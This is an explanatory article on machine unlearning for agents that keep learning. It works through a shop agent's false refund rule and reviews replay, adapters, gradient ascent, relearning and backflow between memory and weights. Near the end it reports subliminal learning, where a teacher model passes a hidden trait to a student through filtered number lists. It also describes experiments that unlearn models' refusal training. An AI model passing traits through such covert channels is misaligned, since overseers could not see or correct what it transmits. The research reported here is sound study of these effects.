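The main drawback is the extra training needed in advance. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues estimate training compute by multiplying the amount of data by the number of layers being trained. By this measure, with four slices, one set of adapters takes 10/16 as much compute as training all the layers on all the data at once, so four orders take 2.5 times as much. The adapters also need more storage as orders are added. In a test with a large image model, they grew sixfold, from 0.21 to 1.26 gigabytes, while the average number of deletions the system could absorb before starting again less than doubled, from 66 to 124.

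In return, deletions become much faster. Over 1,000 requests on a standard image dataset, S3T was 2.8 times faster than SISA, the earlier method from Bourtoule and colleagues that retrains from stored checkpoints, and 25 times faster than retraining the whole model after every request. Before any deletion, three Llama language models trained with S3T nearly always scored within two points of their ordinarily fine-tuned versions on general-knowledge and reasoning tests. As deletions removed slices, image models lost less than 5% of their performance, but some text classifiers lost much more.

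S3T guarantees that no deleted example influences the groups still in use. The agent still falls short of one that was never exposed to the deleted conversation, because it also loses what it learned from the shop's other conversations that week. An agent that learns as it goes also can't train on week 4 before week 1 until week 4 is over. For the first month it can only train in chronological order, so removing a mistake from week 1 means discarding all of the training. To train in several orders, the shop would have to collect its conversations and periodically retrain on all of them.

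### Training lessons apart

The dependence disappears if every adapter trains on the base alone. In the refund example, adapter 2 would then contribute 5 whether or not adapter 1 existed. Removing adapter 1 would leave the right answer, but while both were attached the agent would answer 7:

| How adapter 2 trained | Both attached | Adapter 1 removed |
|---|---|---|
| With adapter 1 attached | 5 | 3 |
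| On the base alone | 7 | 5 |

Training them together gives a good answer now and a bad one after the undo. Training them apart does the reverse.

Kuo, Setlur and colleagues (2025), in *Exact Unlearning of Finetuning Data via Model Merging at Scale*, studied this trade-off with up to 2,500 separate tasks, such as the posts of individual users. They trained the model on each task separately, starting from the same base M₀, and recorded the resulting change in the weights, τ. The combined model is

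M = M₀ + τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τ_T

Subtracting τ₃, the change from training on task 3, gives exactly the model that training on the other tasks alone would have produced. The program doesn't have to store τ₃, because it can recompute it by training on task 3 again with the same random numbers, software and hardware. Removing one task out of 500 this way requires retraining on that task instead of the other 499.

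The changes interfere with each other when combined, as adapters 1 and 2 do when they add up to 7. On a set of facts about 200 invented authors, a model with all 200 changes combined did no better than one that had never trained on the facts. Kuo and colleagues solved this by choosing a random direction for each weight, up or down, before any training. Training on a task could move each weight only in the direction chosen for it or leave it unchanged. The program stores a mask for each task, which lists the weights that task moved, and applies that mask when answering questions about the task. With the masks, the model gave the correct answers a probability of 99%. Deletion stays exact because each mask depends only on its own task. Other methods that build masks from all the tasks together have to retrain on every remaining task after a deletion.

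However, the program must match each question to its task. When the tasks had a lot in common, the separate changes performed worse than a model trained on all the tasks at once. This happened with questions from the programming site Stack Overflow, where training on one user's posts about a programming language helps the model with posts by another. Separate training did best where tasks conflicted or where training on one did little to help with another.

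### Why orthogonal adapters are not independent

*Orthogonal Subspace Projection for Continual Machine Unlearning via SVD-Based LoRA* (2026) restricts each adapter to directions at right angles to the others, so that their changes to the model don't overlap. The paper notes that adapters trained one after another otherwise tend to change the model in overlapping directions, and damage it when a team adds them together. A program called a router can also avoid this by activating only the adapters that suit each input, but it needs memory for all of them and extra time to choose.

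This reduces interference but doesn't guarantee exact removal. Suppose adapter 1 responds only to signs that a message is about refunds, and adapter 2 only to signs that it is about delivery. If a customer wants a refund for a late parcel, both respond. When adapter 2 trains on such messages with adapter 1 attached, it again learns to contribute 3 instead of 5.

Restricting the directions a new adapter can use can itself make that adapter depend on earlier ones. In O-LoRA, an earlier method that *Latent-LoRA* (2026) describes, each new adapter must avoid the directions that previous ones use. The never-exposed agent would have had no adapter 1 to avoid, so its adapter 2 could have been different. O-LoRA also adds all its adapters together for every input, so irrelevant ones can interfere with earlier tasks.

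### Lessons that need each other

Separate training has another drawback when a question requires two lessons. Chen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, trained one adapter on who is married to whom and another on where the spouses live. The facts were invented or deliberately false, so the models couldn't already know them. For example, one adapter might learn that Zint's spouse is Frosk, and the other that Frosk lives in London. The researchers then combined the adapters, by averaging them or letting a program choose between them, and asked where Zint's spouse lives.

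Accuracy stayed below 10% in models with 3 to 70 billion weights. Asking the models to reason step by step didn't fix this. Results improved when the researchers added a third adapter trained directly on the combined facts, but then the model no longer had to combine the facts itself.

Chen and colleagues explain the failure with a simplified one-layer model. An adapter trained on a single fact changes the output for inputs that resemble its training question. The combined question partly resembles both training questions, so both adapters affect the output, and the model produces a mixture of two answers instead of using the first to find the second. The proof doesn't cover models with many layers, although the experiments suggest the same explanation. Storing the facts in separate adapters can't fully explain the failure, because language models often struggle to join two facts without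 writing out the steps. But Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which writing out the steps did help after all the weights were trained together.

A memory store works much better here because the model can combine separate records in its context. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the model combined records to connect a consulting firm to the chief financial officer's wife.

The shop could compromise by training one adapter for refunds, one for delivery and one for products, each on the base model alone, with a router to choose between them. On day 30 the engineers would discard the refund adapter and train a new one without the $140 conversation. The lessons about the courier and the kettle, which are in the other two adapters, would be unaffected. However, the agent might do worse on questions that span these topics, such as whether to refund a parcel that looks lost only because the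 courier's tracking page is a day behind. The shop would also have to choose the topics before it knew which lesson would turn out to be false.

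## Removing one lesson from weights that have trained further

Dividing lessons among adapters helps only if the shop did it before the mistake. Suppose the shop instead trained all the model's weights every night, so that training on day 3 and on the 27 nights since changed the same weights. To match the never-exposed agent, the engineers must remove one lesson and leave the weights as training on the other nights alone would have made them. A model with a single weight shows why this is hard.

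### One weight and two lessons

The weight starts at 0. Training on a lesson moves the weight halfway to that lesson's target. The target is 4 for lesson A, the unwanted one, and 0 for lesson B.

The final weight depends on the order of the two lessons. If A comes first, it moves the weight from 0 to 2, and B then moves it back to 1. If B comes first, the weight stays at 0, and A then moves it to 2. The never-exposed model trains only on B and ends at 0.

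Now suppose the engineers recorded that A added 2 to the weight, and they subtract 2 at the end:

| Order of lessons | Final weight | After subtracting A's change | Never-exposed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, then A | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| A, then B | 1 | −1 | 0 |

Subtracting A's change gives the right answer if A came last. If B followed, subtracting the full change removes too much, because B had already reversed half of it. B's change also depended partly on A. B lowered the weight by 1, but without A it would have left the weight unchanged.

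In this model the engineers could correct the error by subtracting 1 instead of 2. A neural network offers no such shortcut. Let δ be the difference between the weights of the exposed model and those of its never-exposed twin. When both train on the same later example, the difference becomes approximately

δ_new ≈ (I − ηH) δ

where I is the identity matrix, η is the learning rate and H is a matrix that gives the change in every weight's gradient when any weight changes. In the one-weight model, the whole bracket is simply ½. For a model the size of GPT-3, H has 175 billion rows and as many columns, and it is different at every step. Nobody can multiply thousands of such matrices to find out how much of the day 3 lesson is left.

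An agent's performance on an old lesson can also fall and then partly recover during later training. *ACLArena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained an agent on mathematics, search, online shopping and following instructions, in that order. Its score on a search test was 45.2 after the search stage, fell to 14.6 after the shopping stage, and rose to 33.5 after the last stage, which didn't train search. A test score is only an indirect sign of what has happened to the weights, but a correction that assumed steady fading would clearly have been wrong here.

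### Subtracting recorded changes in practice

Graves, Nagisetty and Ganesh proposed undoing lessons by subtraction in *Amnesiac Machine Learning* (2020). During training, the team lists which examples were in each batch and saves the change that each batch made to the weights. To remove a set of examples F from the final weights θ, it computes

θ − Σ Δ_b, summed over every batch b that contained an example from F

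where Δ_b is the saved change. *Evaluating Machine Unlearning via Epistemic Uncertainty* (2022) classes this as an imperfect method without guarantees, and the one-weight model shows one reason for that.

A second problem is that a batch usually contains other examples, and subtraction removes their contribution too. If the shop saved one change per night, subtracting night 3's change would remove what the model learned from every conversation that day. According to *Efficient Knowledge Deletion from Trained Models through Layer-wise Partial Machine Unlearning* (2024), the method works for a few examples, but the model gets worse as more batches are affected, and large batches do more damage to what it should keep.

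Storage is also a limit, because each saved change is as large as the model. Thirty nightly changes to a model the size of GPT-3 would take up about 10,500 gigabytes. A team can store less if it knows in advance which data it might have to remove, but the shop had no reason to suspect the $140 conversation.

### Running the training again

The dependable method is replay, which means restoring a checkpoint from before the lesson and repeating the later training without it. Engineers first have to decide how to leave the lesson out, because deleting a conversation and closing the gap moves every later conversation up a place, possibly into a different batch. It can also change the number of training steps, and with it the learning rate at each step.

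Abdullah X (2025), in *Unlearning at Scale*, describes a system that leaves the gap open. During the original training, it keeps a log of every microbatch, a small group of examples that the processor handles together. Each entry takes 32 bytes and includes the random seed, the learning rate and the optimizer step to which the microbatch belongs. A separate list gives the examples in order. To remove some of them, the system does the following:

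1. It finds the earliest step that used one of the unwanted examples and loads the latest checkpoint saved before that step.
2. It makes a new copy of the training data without those examples.
3. It works through the log again from that point, with the same seeds, learning rates and groupings. Wherever the log calls for a removed example, it inserts a dummy text with a weight of zero.

The dummy has no effect because the system sums the losses in a batch. If it averaged them over the real examples, removing one of four would raise each remaining example's share from a quarter to a third. The system also skips a step if it has no real examples left, because even a gradient of zero would alter the optimizer's saved state.

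Abdullah X tested the system on three open models that had already completed their main training. For each model, a reference run used the original data file but gave the unwanted examples zero weight.

| Model | Numbers compared | Examples removed |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 162,322,944 | Four selections, from 0.1% to 5% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 2,775,208,960 | A random 5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1,498,482,688 | 400 of 4,000 |

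In every test, the replayed model and its optimizer state matched the reference run bit for bit. An exact match is a far stronger result than two models giving similar answers. However, the replay and the reference run share most of their code, so a mistake in that code could affect both unnoticed. Each test also used a single graphics processor with fixed software, whereas large models train on many processors at once.

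The match is exact for one version of the never-exposed model. With Pythia 160M, Abdullah X also tried dropping the unwanted examples from their batches, and repacking the remaining examples into new batches. Both approaches produced different weights from the zero-weight method in all four selections. Each result is a valid version of how the rest of the learning could have gone.

The tests also don't show that any behaviour disappeared. The Llama model scored almost the same on the 400 removed questions before and after the deletion. Abdullah X didn't test the model on those questions before training, so it may never have learned the answers.

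A team that first considers this method on day 30 is too late, because the method requires the log, a suitable checkpoint, the original data and training that was repeatable from the start. The log takes up little space. For Pythia 2.8B, the log and the list of examples took up about 4 megabytes, compared with 11 gigabytes for a single checkpoint.

### How much of the run must be repeated

Suppose a team wants to remove k examples scattered at random through a training run. They divide the run into k + 1 stretches that have the same average length, so the earliest example lies on average 1/(k + 1) of the way through. Everything from there on has to run again, which is a share of about

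1 − 1/(k + 1) = k/(k + 1)

| Examples removed | Average share of the run to repeat |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 20 | 95.2% |
| 203 | 99.5% |
| 1,013 | 99.9% |

Abdullah X gives the same figures, which assume a checkpoint immediately before the earliest removed example. In the test with Pythia 2.8B, the first of the 1,013 removed examples appeared in step 2 of 1,266, so the replay began at the start. It took 3,136 seconds, compared with 3,183 for the original training.

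The replay is shorter when the unwanted examples sit together near the end of training. For 203 late examples in the Pythia 160M run, it could start from step 750 and repeat 41% of the steps. Going through the data several times makes the replay longer. In a run with five passes, a single example first appears on average a tenth of the way through, so the team must repeat 90% of the steps.

The shop has only one conversation to remove, but it came early, so going back to the day 2 checkpoint means repeating 28 of the 30 nights of training. Systems such as S3T reduce this retraining by limiting which weights each example can affect, but the shop would have needed to adopt such a system before day 3. As with a memory store, the engineers must also decide what to do with later conversations that the rule influenced.

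### Training in reverse

Because replay costs so much, most unlearning methods for language models start from the finished weights. The simplest is gradient ascent. Ordinary training lowers the loss on an example, and gradient ascent raises it by taking the same kind of step in the opposite direction:

w_new = w_old + η ∇L_F(w_old)

L_F is the loss on the data to be removed. The shop would run this on the $140 conversation until the model became unlikely to answer "let me check with my manager".

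In the one-weight model, the loss on lesson A can be (w − 4)²/2, whose gradient is w − 4. With η = ½, the two training orders give these results:

| Steps of gradient ascent | B, then A | A, then B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | −0.5 | −2.75 | 2.25 |
| 3 | −2.75 | −6.125 | 3.375 |

The correct value is still 0 in both columns. Both weights pass it and keep going because the method sets no stopping point. The gap between them grows by half at each step.

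Later methods slow this runaway. Negative preference optimization, or NPO, in effect multiplies each ascent step by

2p^β / (p^β + p₀^β)

where p₀ is the probability of the unwanted answer before unlearning, p is its probability now, and β is a constant. The factor starts at 1 and shrinks as the answer becomes less likely. With β = 1, it is down to 0.18 once the probability has fallen to a tenth of its original value. A variant called SimNPO leaves out the comparison with p₀.

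### Why one recipe cannot suit every history

Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, turned the growing gap into a theorem. They start from a standard they call retrain equivalence. Let θ_u be the unlearned model and θ_r a model retrained without the unwanted data. Their distance is the average squared difference between their predictions on m test inputs:

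d(θ_u, θ_r) = (1/m) Σ ‖Pred(θ_u, xᵢ) − Pred(θ_r, xᵢ)‖²

Retrain equivalence holds if d is at most a chosen tolerance ε. This is a weaker standard than that of Bourtoule and colleagues because it compares only predictions on a test set, not the weights.

The theorem concerns local unlearning, meaning methods that use only gradients computed on the data to be removed. Yu and colleagues take a linear model with many more weights than it needs and train it on the same two datasets in both orders, which gives θ_AB and θ_BA. They then apply t identical steps of gradient ascent to both. After some number of steps, the distance between the two models satisfies

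d(θ_AB, θ_BA) ≥ C (1 + ρ)^(2t)

C and ρ are positive numbers that depend on the data, the step size and the initial difference between the models. The models' predictions move apart exponentially.

The proof follows the pattern of the table. When one model's update is subtracted from the other's, the targets cancel and only the difference Δ in weights remains:

Δ_t = (I + M)^t Δ₀

M depends on the inputs being removed and on the step size. In the one-weight model, M is ½, so the gap grows by a factor of 1.5. If both models were within ε of the same retrained model, they could be at most 4ε apart, so once they are farther apart than that, at least one of them has failed to stay within ε of the retrained model.

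The theorem rules out a recipe that ignores a model's history and still works for all histories, but some models can still be repaired. In the one-weight model, a single step with η = 1 takes the B-then-A weight from 2 to 0, and a single step with η = ⅓ takes the other weight from 1 to 0. The engineers need to know the training order to choose the right step.

It also assumes that both orders have the same retrained target, which isn't always true. If the retained lessons came in a different order, the two models trained without the removed lesson would differ too. Yu and colleagues' experiments on language models avoid this problem.

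### The same four lessons in four orders

The researchers trained five models from the Llama and Qwen families, with about 1 to 14 billion weights, on four sets of examples. General instructions, facts about invented authors, and school mathematics always came in that order. The fourth set taught the model to refuse unsafe requests, and they placed it first, second, third or last. They then used gradient ascent, NPO or SimNPO to make the model unlearn the refusals. Because the other three sets kept their order, all four versions of a model have the same never-exposed twin, which was trained on only those three sets.

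The table shows how far gradient ascent reduced the average log probability of refusing. A higher number means more forgetting.

| Position of the refusal training | Llama 3.2, 1 billion | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Qwen 2.5, 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7.89 | 14.85 | 0.12 |
| Second | 5.34 | 7.20 | 1.37 |
| Third | 6.35 | 8.22 | 2.70 |
| Last | 0.18 | 2.92 | −0.86 |

The models were slowest to unlearn the lesson they had learned last. In the Qwen model, that lesson grew stronger, as the minus sign shows. Yu and colleagues report one exception to this pattern among their 15 combinations of model and method, but their published scores contain two, both for SimNPO on Qwen models.

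A lesson was easier to subtract when it came last. Gradient ascent behaves differently, and the one-weight model suggests why. Right after lesson A, the weight is closer to A's target, so the gradient is smaller and the first step backwards is 1, compared with 1.5 if B came in between. That can't be the full explanation, because some Llama models that began with nearly identical predictions still diverged during unlearning. Slow forgetting also often came with less damage to other abilities, so it isn't simply a failure.

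The order affected skills that nobody was trying to remove. With gradient ascent, the 14-billion-weight Qwen model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose by about 6 points when the refusals had come first and fell by 22.5 points when they had come third. Yu and colleagues report a spread between orders of over 20%.

These figures show changes in accuracy, and the researchers didn't train the never-exposed twin, so we can't know from this experiment which order came closest to it. Most of the results also come from a single run, though the divergence remained when the researchers repeated the test on a small Qwen model with four random seeds. All the training used LoRA, so the results apply most directly to a single adapter that has learned many lessons, like the one the shop trained every night in the previous section.

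In a smaller experiment, the training order also determined whether unlearning one wording of an answer suppressed another. The researchers taught a Llama model three responses, two wordings of an unsafe answer and one refusal, in all six possible orders, then unlearned only one of the unsafe wordings. The other wording also became much less likely in the two orders where the unlearned one had come first, but it survived in the other four. The shop could likewise suppress "let me check with my manager" and find that the agent now says "I'll need to get this approved".

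Yu and colleagues exclude three kinds of method from their result: those that also use the retained data, those that prepare for unlearning during training, and certified procedures, which offer a mathematical guarantee but need stronger assumptions or more access. They summarise the trade-off as a triangle, in which a method can't ignore the training history, use only the data to be removed and still achieve retrain equivalence. Replay achieves retrain equivalence by using both the training history and the retained data.

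### When the retained data resembles the removed data

One refinement is to combine gradient ascent on the unwanted examples with ordinary training on the retained data. Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025) argue in *Ascent Fails to Forget* that this often fails too, because the two sets of data are related.

They begin with examples removed at random. A model that never saw these examples should do about as well on them as on any other new examples. If F is the number removed, the probability that its accuracy on them differs from its test accuracy by ε or more is at most

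2 exp(−2Fε²)

For 1,000 examples and a difference of 5 percentage points, this is about 1.3%. Gradient ascent trains the model to do badly on the removed examples, which moves it away from the never-exposed model. The shop's twin would still ask a manager about a refund that looked fraudulent. Training the agent never to mention a manager could make it handle such cases worse than the twin does.

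The problem is clearest when the removed and retained examples all teach exactly the same thing. Take one weight w, a loss of e^(−w) for every example and a small penalty λw²/2 that keeps w from growing too large. Removing some of the examples leaves the average loss unchanged, so the original and the retrained model have the same weight. With λ = 0.1, it is about 1.75. The combined method minimises

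average loss on retained data − average loss on removed data + λw²/2

The two averages are equal and cancel, so only the penalty is left, and it drives w to 0. This erases everything the model had learned, when the engineers wanted a model identical to the one they already had. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues prove that, in a range of less extreme cases, the combined method moves the weights away from the retrained model from the start, so stopping early doesn't help.

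Further training on the retained data may not repair the damage. In a small example with two weights, two of the 14 data points are removed. The retrained model classifies 11 of the remaining 12 correctly. The combined method settles on a different solution that gets only 10 right, and ordinary training can't leave it because every small change to the weights increases the loss.

They also compared 100 unlearned image-recognition models with 100 retrained ones. In most settings, the methods either changed the model very little or broke it. Some runs seemed to remove just ten random images successfully, but only with the right learning rate and stopping point, which the researchers could identify only by looking at the final score. The combined method worked for one set of images, 0.2% of the data, using about a quarter of the computation that retraining needs. The criticism doesn't apply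 to methods that avoid gradient ascent, such as estimating each example's influence and correcting for it.

### Lessons that come back

An agent that learns every night keeps training after unlearning, and several studies have found that harmless training can bring back what a model had apparently forgotten.

Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, took a Llama model that had learned facts about 200 invented authors and made it unlearn ten of them. They used gradient ascent, NPO or SCRUB until the model no longer gave those authors' full names when asked. Then they trained it a little further on one of two sets of questions. The first set covered other facts about the same ten authors, such as their birthplaces. The second covered the full names of different authors, with questions phrased like the forgotten ones.

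With all three methods, training on the questions about different authors restored more of the forgotten names than training on the questions about the same authors. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, a few training steps on the different-author questions restored some names, while the same-author questions restored none. SCRUB suppressed the names fastest, but further training could restore them completely.

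This contradicts the explanation in *BLUR* (2025), a collection of tests for unlearning, which linked the return of forgotten knowledge to how closely the new training data matched its topic. Yoon and colleagues point out that the datasets in those tests differed in size, so the model trained for more steps on some than on others. When they allowed every dataset the same number of steps and counted the best result, most of the advantage of related topics disappeared. In one set of tests, meaningless filler text restored the forgotten knowledge about as well as text on the same subject.

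If sentence form matters this much, the shop has a problem, because it can't stop training on its nightly conversations about small refunds, and their wording is almost the same as that of conversations about large ones. Yoon and colleagues found that rewording the unwanted examples in many ways before unlearning made the lesson less likely to return and reduced the damage to other abilities.

Unlearned knowledge may return because unlearning makes a model less likely to give any answer that contains the knowledge, but doesn't change which answer it would give if it gave one. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes this explanation for knowledge gained in fine-tuning, the training that follows a model's main training. If so, anything that later weakens the suppression would bring back the old answer.

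Fazel, Maheri and Haddadi (2026), in *When Forgotten Facts Return*, traced a more specific cause in a simpler kind of model. The model stores a row of numbers for each person, place or thing and uses them to judge whether a fact is likely to be true. To remove a fact about a person, an unlearning method changes that person's row, which also makes the model less accurate on other facts about them. Later training corrects those errors by moving the row back, and this restores the forgotten fact too. In the shop, unlearning the refund rule might also make the agent worse at ordinary refunds, and the next few nights of training could bring the rule back while correcting that. Nobody has shown that language models relearn in exactly this way.

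Fazel and colleagues also measure the return more carefully than most studies. A never-exposed model can work out some of the missing facts from new training data, and this shouldn't count against the unlearning method. They therefore give both models the same further training and define

leakage = rise in the unlearned model − rise in the never-exposed model

where each rise is the increase in how highly the model ranks the forgotten facts. For example, if a week of training raises the share of large refunds sent to a manager from 5% to 30% in the repaired agent, and from 5% to 10% in its twin, the leakage is 20 percentage points. One existing method left the forgotten facts ranked nearly as low as in the never-exposed model, but further training then brought back, beyond the twin's own rise, about as much as the method had removed. A new method that predicts how later training will move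 the rows reduced leakage by 46% to 82% compared with the strongest existing one.

A model can also match its never-exposed twin's outputs almost perfectly and still learn differently. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers trained an exposed model to copy a never-exposed one until their outputs were nearly indistinguishable. When they then trained both on the unwanted material, the exposed model learned it much faster. A network that started from random weights and copied the same outputs did not have this head start. The shop's repaired agent might therefore readopt the false rule sooner than its twin would adopt it if both encountered another misleading refund case.

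The shop could check for this by letting the repaired agent train for another week and testing it again. But it would need the twin for comparison to know how much of any return was due to the old lesson, and a shop that can build the twin can simply use it as its agent.

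## When an experience has spread between memory, weights and later data

So far, the shop's agent has kept its lessons either in a memory store or in weights, but an agent can use both. Suppose it writes notes during the day, and every night the shop trains its model on that day's conversations. On day 3, the false refund rule enters both the store and the weights. By day 30, the two have been influencing each other for 27 days, so the engineers may remove the rule completely from one and still see it return.

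### How a deleted lesson comes back

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Unlearning*, call this return backflow. It can run in either direction.

Suppose the engineers clean the memory store but don't change the weights. On day 31, a customer asks for a $120 refund. No note mentions a manager any more, but training has made "let me check with my manager" a likely reply, so the agent sends it. It then writes a case note, "$120, escalated". The next search about a large refund returns that note, and within a week or so the rule is back in the weekly summary.

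Now suppose the shop removes the rule from the model's weights but leaves the memory store unchanged. The agent retrieves the old refund procedure and passes the $120 request to a manager. That night the shop trains the model on the conversation, and the model begins to learn the rule again.

Even a small trace of the old behavior in the weights can restart this loop. If the cleaned weights still produce the manager reply for 5% of large refunds, the chance that the agent writes at least one new escalation note over 20 such refunds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A 5% rate might be accepted as successful unlearning in a model without a memory, but when an agent takes notes, a single slip can influence many later requests.

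### Cleaning the store and the weights together

Wang and colleagues' remedy, Synchronized Backflow Unlearning or SBU, cleans the memory first and the weights second.

In the store, SBU puts the identifiers of the unwanted records on a blocklist, so a search can't return them even if an old index still contains them. It then follows a graph of dependencies to the derived memories. It deletes those that no remaining source supports and marks affected reflections as outdated. (The paper's formulas are stricter and remove every descendant.) The blocklist can't stop backflow by itself, because a note that the agent writes afresh has a new identifier. Preventing that is the job of the second step, which trains the weights to minimise

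L = L_retained + λT² · KL(p ‖ p_random)

L_retained is the ordinary training loss on the data to keep. The second term measures how far the model's predictions p on the data to remove lie from p_random, the predictions of a copy with random, untrained weights. The constant λ sets the strength of the forgetting, and T smooths both sets of predictions. Wang and colleagues clean the store first so that the deleted text can't re-enter the weights during this training.

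Training the model toward random predictions is meant to make it uncertain, whereas gradient ascent tends to make it confidently wrong. Uncertainty may be suitable when the model has to forget a secret, but it isn't when an agent has to lose a habit, because an agent that never had the experience would pay a $140 refund without being uncertain about it.

Wang and colleagues tested SBU on a medical model with 8 billion weights and a store of 2,000 entries. The table shows the results of removing 100 questions that came from MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions. The last column shows how well an attacker can tell from the model's loss whether a question was in its training data, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

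| What they cleaned | Accuracy on removed questions | Accuracy on new questions | Attacker's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.3% | 91.0% | 0.637 |
| Memory only | 85.7% | 88.3% | 0.621 |
| Weights only | 74.3% | 91.0% | 0.583 |
| Both | 73.0% | 92.5% | 0.552 |

Cleaning both the weights and the memory reduced the attacker's accuracy the most. Most of that drop came from cleaning the weights. Cleaning the memory lowered accuracy by a further 1.3 points, which is no larger than the variation between runs.

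It is also unclear whether accuracy should have fallen so far. Before the removal, the agent did no better on these questions than on new ones, so an agent that had never seen the removed questions might also have answered about nine in ten of them correctly. SBU looks better on another collection, MedMCQA, where it scored 71.3% on the removed questions, close to the 72.0% scored by an agent whose store had been rebuilt without the removed records.

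These tests don't show how often backflow happens. Wang and colleagues report it in a diagnostic case study, but in their main experiments they question the agent soon after the removal. Xu and colleagues, who reviewed the evidence for SBU, found no test that rechecked the removal after a later change to the agent.

### Repairing an adapter and its store

Zhao and colleagues provide a clearer comparison of one-sided and joint repair. They applied MemoRepair, their program for withdrawing and rebuilding derived records, to a published LoRA adapter trained on ToolBench records to use online services. MemoRepair treats the adapter as a derived item in its graph, so the log shows which training records the adapter should forget. An unlearning method called LUNE then repairs the weights.

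In the table, stale use is the share of later actions that used invalid information. Suppression measures how thoroughly the adapter has stopped reproducing the removed data. The last column is Zhao and colleagues' task score, which would be zero if the event had done no damage.

| Repair | Stale use | Suppression | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 8.7% | −7.42 |
| Weights only | 83.4% | 85.7% | −3.00 |
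| Store only | 0% | 12.5% | −5.22 |
| Both | 0% | 86.4% | −1.86 |

After the weights-only repair, the agent kept using old summaries and procedures from the memory store. The store-only repair withdrew those records but left the adapter almost unchanged.

A suppression score of 86.4% may be closer to complete removal than it appears, because even an adapter retrained on only the remaining data scored 91.8%. Retraining took 8.4 times as much computation as LUNE. About 15% of LUNE's repairs failed MemoRepair's checks, and Zhao and colleagues say they don't claim exact erasure from the weights.

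The experiment shows that when a team cleans only the memory or only the weights, a lesson can survive in the other. It doesn't show the lesson spreading back into the cleaned part, because Zhao and colleagues measured both parts after the repair and didn't let a half-repaired agent keep learning.

### Several routes to the same fact

A team that has cleaned the model and the memory store may still overlook the agent's tools. In *Can Agents Truly Forget?*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested three routes to a fact: the weights, the memory store and a web search. They started with two models with 8 billion weights each, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, which had learned facts about 200 invented authors. They used three methods to make the models unlearn ten of these authors, then asked about those ten with the model alone, with a memory store, with a search tool, and with both. The score is again F1,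 which measures word overlap.

Adding the store raised the score on the forgotten authors in five of the six combinations of model and method. The increase was largest for a Qwen model that had unlearned by the KL method, which combines gradient ascent with a penalty for changing the model's other predictions. By itself, this model scored 16.8%, the lowest of the three Qwen models, so a team that tested only the models would have picked it. With the store it scored 30.1%, and with the store and search together it scored 36.9%, the highest of the three.

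The reason for the rise is uncertain because the paper describes its set-up inconsistently. According to one caption, neither the store nor the search pages ever contained the forgotten authors, but the description of the search pages includes profiles of all 200 authors. If the search pages did contain the forgotten authors, the agent may have looked up the answers. If they didn't, the extra text may have helped the model recall the answers from its weights, or only helped it phrase its answers more like the correct ones.

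F1 can't settle this, because wrong answers also share words with right ones. In one example, an answer about a different author scored 16.9%.

Low scores can also mislead. Search alone lowered scores on both forgotten and retained authors. One Qwen model with search returned empty answers to 58% of the questions about forgotten authors, which is a breakdown rather than forgetting. The main results also don't include a never-exposed agent, which would show what score to expect when there is nothing to forget.

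The shop should therefore test its repaired agent with its notes, tickets and tools attached, and check the agent's actions as well as its score.

### Notes written under a removed adapter

Suppose the shop trains an adapter every night instead of the whole model, and on day 30 the engineers detach it. This restores the base model exactly, but the memory store still holds 27 days of notes that the agent wrote with the faulty adapter attached. The base model never learned the refund rule, but it will read "over $100, escalated" in case after case and probably escalate those refunds too.

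None of the experiments above tests this directly. The closest is Zhao and colleagues' weights-only repair, after which 83.4% of actions still used invalid information. But the stale records in that experiment came from the removed data, while the shop's case notes came from the adapter's influence on the agent's behaviour.

An ordinary provenance log wouldn't show that influence, because it links records and a rule in the adapter isn't a record. Suppose the agent escalated a case on day 20 only because of its weights, and wrote the case note without retrieving anything about refunds. The log would show the note as a new observation with no suspect source, so a program that follows links from the day 3 line would leave it in use.

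The engineers could close this gap by also logging which version of the adapter was attached when the agent wrote each record. They could then find everything written under a version that had trained on day 3. This would include every note since, even those on the courier and the kettle, so they would need a way to sort them. One option is to have the restored agent rewrite each note from the saved conversation. It would probably write the courier note much as before. This works less well for the refund cases, because the old agent took part in those conversations and sent the customers to a manager.

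### The remaining data may contain the lesson

Machine unlearning usually assumes that the data left after a removal is what the never-exposed model would have trained on, which isn't true for an agent that trains on its own experience. After day 3, the agent with the false rule helped write every conversation, so the never-exposed agent would have had different ones to train on.

The one-weight model from the previous section shows how much this can matter. As before, the weight starts at 0, and lesson A moves it to 2. Suppose that every later night the shop trains the model on the agent's own replies. The replies reflect the weight, so an agent with a weight of 2 produces training examples whose target is 2. The engineers then go back to the start, remove lesson A, and train on all the later examples exactly as recorded:

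| Nights after lesson A | Original agent | Replay without lesson A | Never-exposed agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1.75 | 0 |
| 27 | 2 | 2.00 | 0 |

After 27 nights, the replay has restored almost the entire lesson from examples that the original agent wrote. A replay that matches the original training bit for bit would still produce this wrong result.

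Data from other sources weakens the effect. If staff write half of each night's examples, all with the correct target of 0, the replayed weight rises to 0.625 after two nights and then declines.

The engineers could also leave out every later conversation in which the agent mentions a manager. This would remove the visible copies of the rule, along with some useful experience of large refunds. But recent experiments suggest that a model can sometimes learn a lesson from text that has no visible trace of it.

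### Subliminal learning

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning. They gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a love of owls, and had it continue lists of numbers. They then filtered out anything but numbers and trained a "student" model on the lists. The student never saw the word "owl" in this training, yet became more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that this worked when teacher and student came from the same base model, but not when, for example, GPT-4.1 taught a Qwen model.

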